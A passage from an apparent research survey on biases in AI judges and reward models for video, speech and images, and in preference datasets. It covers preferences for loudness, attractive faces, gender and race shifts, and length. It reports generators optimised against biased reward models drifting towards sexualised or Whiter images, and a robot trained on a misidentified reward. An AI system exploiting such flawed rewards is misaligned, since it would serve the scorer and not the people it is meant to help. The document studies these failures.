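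Some judges may barely detect mild changes in motion. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of their own base reward model. The classifier distinguished original from frozen clips with 96% accuracy, but original from doubled clips with only 53%, about the same as guessing. After they gave the reward model the differences between successive frames as an extra input and trained it on altered clips, it chose the original every time. *CoRe* (2026) also found that training a generator against a biased video judge can make its videos more static.

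Some video judges also compress their scores, giving good and bad videos nearly the same score. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, to score 240 videos from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.20 to 0.26, depending on how they read out the score. Giving it explicit criteria raised the higher figure to 0.47. Compression leaves smaller gaps between good and bad videos, so even a weak bias can change which one wins, though compression is not itself a preference for any feature. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.50 on a larger set.

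The order of the videos also matters. When Tang and colleagues had a judge compare 48 pairs of videos in both orders, it changed its verdict on 79% of them. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on 50%, so this one mostly chose by position. Neither team varied sharpness alone, so these experiments don't measure a bias towards sharp video.

### Loudness, wording and delivery in speech judges

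In speech, it is especially easy to change one feature of a clip without changing the others. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of speech quality, five of which could compare two clips. The table gives the win rate of the clip with the feature, again counting a tie as half a win.

| Clip with the feature | Compared with | Judges' preference | Listeners' preference |
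|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | Same clip at normal volume | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | Concise wording, same meaning | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.403 | 0.217 |

The human figures come from 15 listeners and 60 pairs, only 12 of which tested loudness, so small differences between people and judges mean little. The listeners liked louder clips at least as much as the judges did. Huo and colleagues still call the preference for loudness a fault, because turning up the volume does not improve the speech. A developer who used such a judge to compare speech generators could choose a louder generator over a better one.

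Clip length did not explain the preference for richer wording. Adding silence to the concise clip until it was as long as the richer one lowered its preference against the unpadded clip to 0.41, and repeating the speech lowered it to 0.46. The richer clip still won, at 0.70, against a padded clip of equal length.

Background noise had little effect on verdicts in the one relevant test. *AudioJudge* (2025) added white noise almost as strong as the speech to spoken chatbot answers. GPT-4o-Audio kept 85% of its verdicts for answers it had chosen, 93% for those it had not chosen and 73% for ties. Because it was judging the answers, where noise should matter little, the test does not show whether a judge of sound quality overrates clean recordings. Both audio studies used speech, so neither measured a bias in judges of music.

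### How far the comparison with text goes

The closest parallel with text is elaborate wording. The speech judges rewarded it much as GPT-4o-mini did in text, and neither rewarded filler. Since the speech judges are built on models that also process language, this bias may have carried over from text. Judges of text and video also share order bias, though it was much stronger in the video test than in recent text judges.

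Like markdown, brightness and loudness change how an output is presented but not its content. However, headings can help a reader find something, whereas a listener who wants a louder clip can turn up the volume. Most of Soumik's text judges preferred markdown far more strongly than the speech judges preferred louder clips. The brightness effects are harder to compare because they are reported as percentage changes in a score, which do not convert into win rates.

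Visual detail in images is analogous to length in text, and some judges penalise both, but the proposed causes differ. Curated training data may explain the penalty on long answers, while the way CLIP matches pictures with captions may explain the penalty on visual detail. If both explanations are right, rebalancing the preference data could remove the penalty on length, but the penalty on detail might remain until developers changed the base model or its training objective.

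## People in pictures: attractiveness, gender, race and human figures

A judge that favours attractive pictures may also favour pictures of attractive people, which is harder to defend because a better-looking sitter does not make a portrait a better photograph. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett traced the preference for attractive faces from human raters to reward models and then to generated pictures.

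*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) distinguishes attractiveness bias (treating people differently because of their looks) from the halo effect (crediting attractive people with unrelated good traits). A rater who judges a picture to be well made because the face in it is attractive shows something close to a halo effect.

### How raters rank faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They told everyone that all the faces were AI-generated, but two of the four in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

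The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes cannot affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

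Only the fidelity result clearly shows a bias, because someone who is asked for an aesthetic preference and prefers a beautiful face has followed the instruction.

Even the fidelity result has an alternative explanation. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just placed first. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this. The researchers also assume that the real photographs are equal in photographic quality. None of them carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but flattering light can improve both a photograph and the face in it. Only 47 people took part across the two instructions, so a larger study is needed to confirm the difference between the instructions.

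### A simulated leaderboard

Leaderboards for image generators, such as LMArena, turn users' choices between pairs of pictures into Elo ratings. Mannering and colleagues tested whether attractive faces could distort such a ranking by treating their participants' choices as matches between real photographs and generated faces. They picked one real and one generated face from each set of four, based on attractiveness. Both groups started at 1,500 points, and they ran 10,000 simulations with the matches in random order.

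| Teams | Mean attractiveness (real, generated) | Lead under fidelity instruction | Lead under aesthetic instruction | Lead overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1, 67.9 | Generated, by 117 | Generated, by 131 | Generated, by 124 |
| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5, 53.7 | Generated, by 3 | Real, by 24 | Real, by 12 |

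A lead of 124 Elo points means an expected win rate of about 67%. The real faces gained much less from being more attractive, partly because their advantage in attractiveness was less than a third as large. The order of the questions is also a problem for the simulation. If participants gave higher attractiveness ratings to faces they had already ranked first, picking teams by those ratings would exaggerate the lead.

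The researchers present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard. On a real leaderboard, many prompts would not produce a face. If one prompt in five produced a face, and two generators were equal on all other prompts, a 67% win rate on faces would become about 53% overall, a lead of roughly 24 rating points. That could still reorder generators with close ratings.

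### Reward models and edited faces

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a model that can strengthen or weaken one labelled attribute, such as "young", "attractive" or "wearing hat". They edited each portrait for each of 40 attributes at four random strengths, producing 16,000 pictures. They used the caption "a photo of a face" throughout and measured how closely each judge's score followed the strength of each edit.

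| Judge | Attribute most strongly correlated with the score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

Attractiveness came fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, and was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores a picture's appeal without using the prompt. HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS all started from CLIP, so they probably learned the preference during training on people's choices. The researchers suggest that ImageReward's preference is weaker because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

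The LAION predictor had some preference training, although the researchers describe it as a control with none. Its developer trained it on people's ratings of pictures from 1 to 10, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) document in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. Training on human ratings therefore does not always make attractiveness the strongest influence on a judge's scores of faces. About 60% of the predictor's training pictures came from a photography contest site, where faces may have mattered less than they do in AI-generated portraits.

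Editing a portrait for attractiveness changes several traits at once, because the label reflects whatever the annotators found attractive. PickScore's scores also rose with youth (0.56), and HPSv2.1's fell with the attribute "chubby" (−0.58).

To rule out editing flaws, the researchers had HPSv3 score unedited photographs, because it was the only one of the five preference-trained judges whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. When they predicted the scores from all 40 attributes at once and removed the weaker predictors step by step, attractiveness was the last one removed.

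More informative captions, which give a judge more to base its score on, weakened the correlation but eliminated it only for ImageReward, when a language model wrote the captions.

Reward models can score a picture of an attractive face higher even when it is technically worse. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, for an attractive face. They then gave a blurred copy of that picture to GPT-Image-2, from 2026, and asked for an unattractive face. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher, although the face had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth.

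### Requests for an unattractive face

An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise in small steps to raise a reward model's score. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with the reward model HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate network trained on human labels.

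With the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps. With SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is meant to reward pictures that follow the prompt, but its average score for PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as they moved further from the prompt. The network that scored attractiveness matched human labels on only 81% of test photographs, so the exact attractiveness figures are uncertain, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in attractiveness.

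Optimisation also changed the apparent gender and age of the people in the pictures. According to a classifier, 61 of 300 faces that PixArt-α generated from three prompts changed from male to female, and only three changed from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed group became younger. When the researchers instead trained two generators on the scores of HPSv2.1 and PickScore, the faces again became more attractive, younger and more often female.

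### Correcting the score

The researchers also tried to remove the bias from the scores without retraining the reward models. Their rule is that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

The squared difference keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness reduces uncertainty about its score. It is zero when the two are independent. A larger λ puts more weight on removing the link between attractiveness and score.

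Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1. A face with attractiveness 0.9 and a score of 10 gets a corrected score of 9.2. A face with attractiveness 0.3 and a score of 9 gets 9.4, and now ranks higher.

The team used 50,000 pictures from five generators, taking 1,000 from each to fit β₀ and β₁ and the rest to test the correction. Across four reward models, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards.

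This is a weak test, because the same network supplied the attractiveness values for both the correction and the evaluation. It shows that the formula removes most of the link between the scores and that network's predictions, but not that the corrected scores are closer to people's judgments of picture quality. Fitting the formula separately for each generator is enough for choosing among one generator's pictures, but a leaderboard would need a single correction for all generators.

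### Sexualised women and drift towards White subjects

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to find out what else changes in pictures of people as the pictures' scores rise. The prompts described ordinary situations, such as a "full body photo" of a woman or man holding a book or eating pizza. A classifier graded each picture for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before and after optimisation, and the researchers counted every grade above "neutral".

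PickScore caused the largest increase. The share of pictures above neutral rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. As a check, the researchers measured how much of each visible person was bare skin:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

With PickScore, this rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The agreement between the two measures matters because a content classifier may be more likely to flag women than men in similar clothing, whereas the skin exposure measure only counts pixels. Neither measure shows that a person would find a given picture sexual.

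For race, the researchers wanted to start from pictures of varied people without naming race in the prompt, so they searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimised the noise with the same prompt and compared the resulting images with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that had started with a non-White subject matched White people best, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men, and optimisation with CLIP changed more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues found the opposite gender drift, but they used a different reward model, HPSv2.1, and prompts about faces instead of jobs.

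Some of the drift towards White subjects may come from the generators, which so rarely produce varied people from neutral prompts that the researchers had to search for unusual noise to get them. ReNO also includes a term that regulates the noise, which could pull images back towards the generator's usual output. But when the researchers optimised for lower scores instead, non-White subjects kept their apparent race more often, so the reward models must account for at least part of the drift. The percentages are only a rough guide to how judges differ, because ReNO's default settings weight each judge's score differently.

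### Job statistics and matched pictures

In the second part of the audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of pictures without optimising anything. For each prompt, they estimated how a score depended on the apparent race and gender of the person:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

Here β₂ is the gender gap, and β₃ is any further difference for particular combinations, such as Black women. Prompts that named a job produced the largest gender gaps. In one collection of computer-generated faces, they made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps. The gaps also followed US employment statistics, with each gender scoring higher for jobs in which it is the majority. The effect was weaker in pictures that included uniforms and workplaces, which give a judge better evidence of the person's job.

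Whether this is a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. *MJ-Bench* (2024), an earlier test of image judges, treats a judge as unbiased if it gives every demographic version of a worker the same score. Yet it has judges rate how likely the person is to do the job, and a judge that knew the employment statistics could correctly give unequal scores. Those statistics would not justify unequal scores for picture quality. They also cannot explain the whole pattern, because judges scored men higher in many jobs that mostly women hold, but did not do the reverse in jobs that mostly men hold.

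The racial rankings depended less on the prompt. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture matches the prompt, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. VQAScore's pattern looks more like a stereotype than a general preference for pictures of White people.

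Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that earrings, facial hair and small background details sometimes changed along with race or gender in the matched pictures, so the pairs are not perfect counterfactuals. These differences could explain a single result, but are less likely to explain similar results across separate collections.

Gender can also affect which pictures enter a training set. Taylor and colleagues examined about 1.2 billion captioned web images that the LAION predictor had scored, and compared the captions with those of the images it scored 6.5 or higher, a common cut-off for training data. They used pointwise mutual information, which is positive when a word appears in the high-scoring set more often than chance would predict:

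PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))]

Of the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest value. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to pass the cut-off. The images are not matched, so the predictor may be responding to how photographers portray women rather than to gender itself. Either way, a developer who filters by this score ends up with a larger share of captions that mention women.

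### From image judges to video generators

Developers also train video generators with image reward models, which score individual frames. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the gender preferences of three such models, then trained the same video generator with each. They generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or reading, and had the models score them against prompts that gave the person's ethnicity but not their gender. They used the same kind of prompt for the videos. The shares of men below are calculated from their balance score, which is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total.

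| Reward model used in training | Its average score for men minus women, in standard deviations | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Training shifted the gender balance of the videos in the direction each reward model preferred, but not in proportion to the strength of the preference. HPSv2.1 favoured women slightly more than CLIP did (−0.07), yet training with it reduced the share of men by 29 percentage points. Training with HPSv2.0, which had a much stronger preference for men, raised their share by about 5 points, although the videos started at 90% men, which left little room for an increase. Testing the reward model alone would therefore have predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

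HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, two versions of the same reward model, favoured different genders, so image judges do not all prefer the same gender.

Cai and colleagues' results on ethnicity conflict with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. HPSv2.0 favoured Middle Eastern people most and White people least, while HPSv2.1 favoured Latino people most. Cai and colleagues report only small differences, but their method converts scores into shares of a whole, which makes gaps look small. HPSv2.0's shares of 17% for Middle Eastern people and 10% for White people correspond to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, nearly as large as its gender gap. The two studies may disagree because Cai and colleagues generated a new scene for each group, so the people differed in setting and pose as well as ethnicity, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched sets of pictures.

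Cai and colleagues report that, in videos of an unspecified "person", training with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 made White people less over-represented. Their measure is each group's actual share minus the share it would have if all groups were equally common, and the published values add up only if that equal share is calculated from just the groups that appeared. If so, White people made up 89% of the people before training, 87% after training with HPSv2.0 and 93% after training with HPSv2.1. The number of ethnic groups that appeared fell from four to two in both cases. After training with PickScore, the White share was 88% and five groups appeared.

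Training also made people's appearance more consistent within each video. Training with HPSv2.0 raised the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender stayed the same in every frame from 88.5% to 98.3%. This is a technical improvement, but Cai and colleagues warn that it can make a skewed set of people look more natural. They tested only image judges, so it is unclear whether reward models built for whole videos have similar preferences.

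### Whether judges favour pictures with people in them

All these experiments compare one person with another. No study appears to have directly tested whether judges favour pictures with people over pictures without them, or whether they favour animals and objects with human features.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues had 11 generators make pictures for 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories and scored the pictures with HPSv3. "Characters" was the highest-scoring category for six generators, including Kolors, which averaged 11.79 for characters and 10.55 overall. But each category had its own prompts, and generators may be better at portraits than at logos or diagrams.

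The LAION predictor shows no simple preference for people. When Taylor and colleagues used it to score about 81,000 works of art, portraits had a median score of 5.90, between cityscapes (5.97) and landscapes (5.87). Abstract paintings had a much lower median, 4.94. In a small sample from their three datasets, landscapes and cityscapes dominated the 27 pictures that scored at least 6.5, and people were the main subject of only 7. People were the main subject of 20 of the 30 pictures that scored between 5.5 and 6.5, and 10 of the 40 that scored below 5.5.

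To test directly whether a judge favours human figures, researchers could take a picture of an empty park bench with the prompt "a bench in a park", then add a person to one copy and a bicycle of similar size to another. They would need the bicycle because judges built on CLIP may penalise any object that the prompt does not mention. If the person raised the score more than the bicycle did, the judge would be responding to the human figure, not just to a fuller scene. To test human-like features, researchers could compare a teapot with a painted face to the same teapot with a painted flower. People would also need to compare the same pictures, since many may prefer a bench with someone on it.

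## What preference datasets record about raters' choices

A rater can see in a second that an answer has headings or that a portrait shows an attractive face, but needs longer to check that the answer is right or that the picture includes everything in the prompt. This suggests that many of the biases in text, images and video have a common origin: raters rely on cues they can see quickly when quality is slow to check, and the judge learns whatever predicts their choices.

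The hypothesis can be tested in this form. If it is true, people should favour the cue in counterfactual pairs, especially when they are short of time. The cue should also predict choices in the preference data, and the better it predicts them, the stronger the bias should be in judges that learned from that data.

### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose length is unrelated to quality, so the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs. Raters identify the better answer in 80 pairs, and the longer one wins 40 of those. In the other 20 they cannot tell, so they pick the longer answer, which brings its total to 60 wins.

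Now suppose raters never make a mistake, but the longer answer really is better in 60 of the 100 pairs, so it again wins 60. The choices alone don't show which of the two cases produced them. In both, a Bradley–Terry model given only the lengths would score the longer answer higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41.

The second case illustrates the rival account, in which a judge becomes biased although its raters are not. Length is useful to the judge because its estimates of quality are imperfect. Suppose its estimate of which answer is better is right 55% of the time. The estimate will favour the shorter answer in 49 of the 100 pairs, but the longer answer will be better in 27 of those, so the judge will be right more often if it always picks the longer answer. If the estimate is right 80% of the time, it will favour the shorter answer in 44 pairs and be right in 32 of them, so the judge should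 follow the estimate. Following the estimate becomes the better strategy once it is right more than 60% of the time. A judge trained on flawless choices can therefore still reward length, especially on tasks where it estimates quality poorly.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of error in simulated robots. They used a known formula instead of human raters to make the choices. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured moving the spoon further in the same direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. The learned reward still correctly predicted 97.6% of choices not used in training. A robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true formula.

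If raters favor longer or more elaborate answers because they rely on quick cues, more time or better instructions should help. But if such answers tend to be better, careful raters will favor them too, and developers need more pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer is the better one.

### How datasets put the question

The way a developer collects choices affects how tempted raters are to rely on a quick cue. The table compares three text datasets with four image datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest of the text procedures. PRISM and Community Alignment come from projects that sought out people with varied backgrounds. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the training data for the reward models HPSv2 and HPSv3, and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes HPDv2.

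| Dataset | Question | Options | Who rates | Time and checking | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (text) | Which answer is better, and by how much? | 2 | 3 to 5 annotators, with specialists for science, code and languages | Web searches encouraged, AI help banned | Required, 10 to 50 words |
| PRISM (text) | How good is each answer, from 1 to 100? | Up to 4 | The user who wrote the prompt | – | Optional |
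| Community Alignment (text) | Which answer is best? | 4 | Usually the user who wrote the prompt | – | Optional |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | Which image do you personally prefer? | 2, ties allowed | The user who wrote the prompt | No limit, but bans for judging too fast | None |
| HPDv2 (images) | How do the images rank on appeal, fit to the prompt and quality? | 4 | 50 annotators without art training | No limit | None |
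| ImageReward (images) | How do they score on fit, fidelity and harmlessness, and how do they rank? | 4 to 9 | Trained annotators | No limit | Scores only |
| HPDv3 (images) | Which is better on aesthetics, fit and coherence? | 2 | 9 to 19 annotators who passed a test | No limit | None |

Most of the image datasets record a single choice that covers both how an image looks and how well it fits the prompt, so a rater can choose on looks alone. Zhang and colleagues avoided this for MPS by having raters judge each quality separately.

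Image raters may not need long to choose, even with no time limit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts comparing paintings had to wait at least 10 seconds before answering, and their median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. People comparing two 450-word stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) took a median of 5.2 minutes, although one reader's median was under two minutes. Both studies were small and careful, so they are weak evidence of how fast people work when they label thousands of pairs for pay.

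There is hardly any direct evidence that haste increases bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, participants who spent longer on the survey tended to show less bias towards attractive faces, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The wording of the instruction had a clearer effect.

Asking raters for reasons might make them pay less attention to surface features. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. About 90% mentioned qualities close to helpfulness, correctness or clarity, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned something like sycophancy. The paper attributes this result to its instructions to focus on substance. But stated reasons are weak evidence of what decided a choice, because a rater drawn to the longer answer may sincerely write that it is "more complete".

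Raters in the text dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* had almost no tendency to favour the first or second answer. Their average verdict was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). The order bias of older AI judges and recent video judges therefore probably did not come from raters like these.

Quality control can remove careless errors without removing a bias that raters share. Wang, Zeng and colleagues discarded samples on which even the three closest verdicts were more than two steps apart. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on annotated pairs with over 95% confidence in the verdict, and admitted only annotators who matched the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. If people agree most readily about features they can see at a glance, such filters will also increase the share of pairs in which those features decided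 the choice. Neither team tested for this effect.

### Reading the tastes in seven datasets

Earlier studies of preference data looked for features that researchers already suspected, such as length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds features without researchers having to specify them in advance.

One method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result captures how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly. The method then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses the difference into 32 numbers and reconstructs it from them. For a typical pair, only about four of the 32 are non-zero. This restriction encourages each number to represent one recognisable contrast, such as more emojis in one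 answer than in the other.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what separates the answers. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its verdicts match the numbers better than chance. Finally, they estimate how each feature z relates to raters' choices, with ℓ as the difference in word count:

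P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature win more often than their length would predict. The researchers convert β into the difference in win rate between answers that have more of the feature than their rival and answers that have less.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The readable features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. The two scores were nearly equal on Chatbot Arena (0.70 and 0.72), so a few visible contrasts accounted for most of what a reward model could learn there. The gap was much larger on HH-RLHF (0.59 and 0.79).

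| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
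| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Across the datasets, raters tended to prefer structured formatting and direct answers. Their other preferences reversed from one community to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, the trait PRISM's participants disliked most. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

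This is a problem for a simple version of the common-origin hypothesis. A joke is as quick to notice as a bulleted list, so speed cannot explain why people reward one in every dataset and the other only in some. At most, speed explains why a cue influences a choice at all. Tastes also varied within a dataset. Community Alignment's annotators strongly favoured lists overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

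The sustainability result fits the rival account better. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF's raters may have disliked evasive answers simply because they wanted an answer, and a judge trained on their choices could learn to penalise honest hedging too. Fein and colleagues measured such a penalty in other reward models.

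The votes against refusals made a reward model worse at judging safety. In many Chatbot Arena pairs, one answer properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not change significantly.

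The answers and the base model stayed the same, so the original labels must have caused much of the failure. But those labels do not seem to reflect haste. A refusal is easy to spot, so someone who asks for sexual or illegal material and votes against a refusal is probably expressing a real preference. The same relabelling changed Chatbot Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

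For most other features, Movva and colleagues report only correlations. Their regressions adjust for length but not for quality, so headings and lists might have an advantage because stronger chatbots use them more.

### Shortcuts that reward models memorise

The identity of the chatbot that wrote an answer does matter to reward models, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found with PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of each dataset, leaving every pair out of five of them. They could then calculate, for each pair,

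memorisation = P(model picks the chosen answer, if the pair was in its training data) − P(model picks it, if the pair was not)

Suppose reward models get a pair right 90% of the time when they have trained on it and 30% of the time when they haven't. The pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.6. The patterns the models learned from other pairs favoured the wrong answer, so they had to learn this pair as an exception. Pairs with high memorisation therefore reveal what those patterns were.

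To find those patterns, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotion, and added the datasets' records of users and chatbots. They trained another network to predict the probabilities in the formula and measured how much each feature contributed.

In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 chatbots, the strongest influence on memorisation was which chatbot had written an answer. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, but they learned to recognise their styles. They favoured the chatbots that people tended to favour, and often failed on an unseen pair in which a less popular chatbot had won. This fits the rival account well. Raters may have preferred those chatbots because their answers were better, in which case style was a valid sign of quality within PRISM, but it stops being one when another model can copy the style without the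 quality. Something similar could explain why all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured text typical of one Qwen model, although they were trained on other data.

Length and compliance worked in much the same way. The reward models predicted that the longer or more complex answer would win, and had to memorise cases where a brief answer won, sometimes one of a single word. They also predicted that compliance would beat refusal. Sycophancy contributed little overall. The reward models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, although a general preference for agreement would be expected to help them on such pairs.

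In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, meant to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics, and treat the pattern as an accident of how the dataset was put together. But these people may also have had different tastes, since Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists over paragraphs in the dataset varied significantly with education. If so, the reward models failed on their choices because most of the training data recorded what other people like.

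Verhoeven and colleagues also found that training improved reward models' judgements most on pairs where people had a strong preference, although memorising individual cases would be most useful for pairs where the preference was weak.

The study probably overstates memorisation in ordinary reward models, because the researchers trained for three passes through the data even though accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. The links between features and memorisation are correlations, and each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five reward models. A smaller run with a model three times the size gave the same main results.

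### Where judges and people part

Neither of these studies asked people to judge counterfactual pairs, so neither can show whether raters like a cue for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues did ask people to judge such pairs, for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made the pairs with double rewrites, as Reber and colleagues had done. They also tested three AI judges and four reward models trained on a collection of preference data from Skywork.

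The reward models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time (47.5%), but still far more often than people did (20.9%). Reward models and people made similar choices about lists. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, while the AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. Overall, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

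People therefore liked lists for their own sake, as the common-origin hypothesis predicts, but disliked padding and jargon. This is not a fair test of the hypothesis for hurried raters, who might have been more impressed by jargon. Each rater judged at most three pairs per study, had several minutes for the task and had to justify every choice. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about. Raters also disagreed with one another, most of all about length, so no judge could have matched them perfectly.

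The training data accounts for part of the pattern. In the researchers' sample of training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon, and the reward models also favoured lists much more than jargon. The training data does not obviously explain why the reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, because vagueness was no more closely linked to being chosen in the sample than in people's verdicts on the edited pairs.

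Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in Skywork's training data as human, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that the collection combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. Some of the preference for lists could therefore have come from an AI judge.

### Repairing a judge with edited pairs

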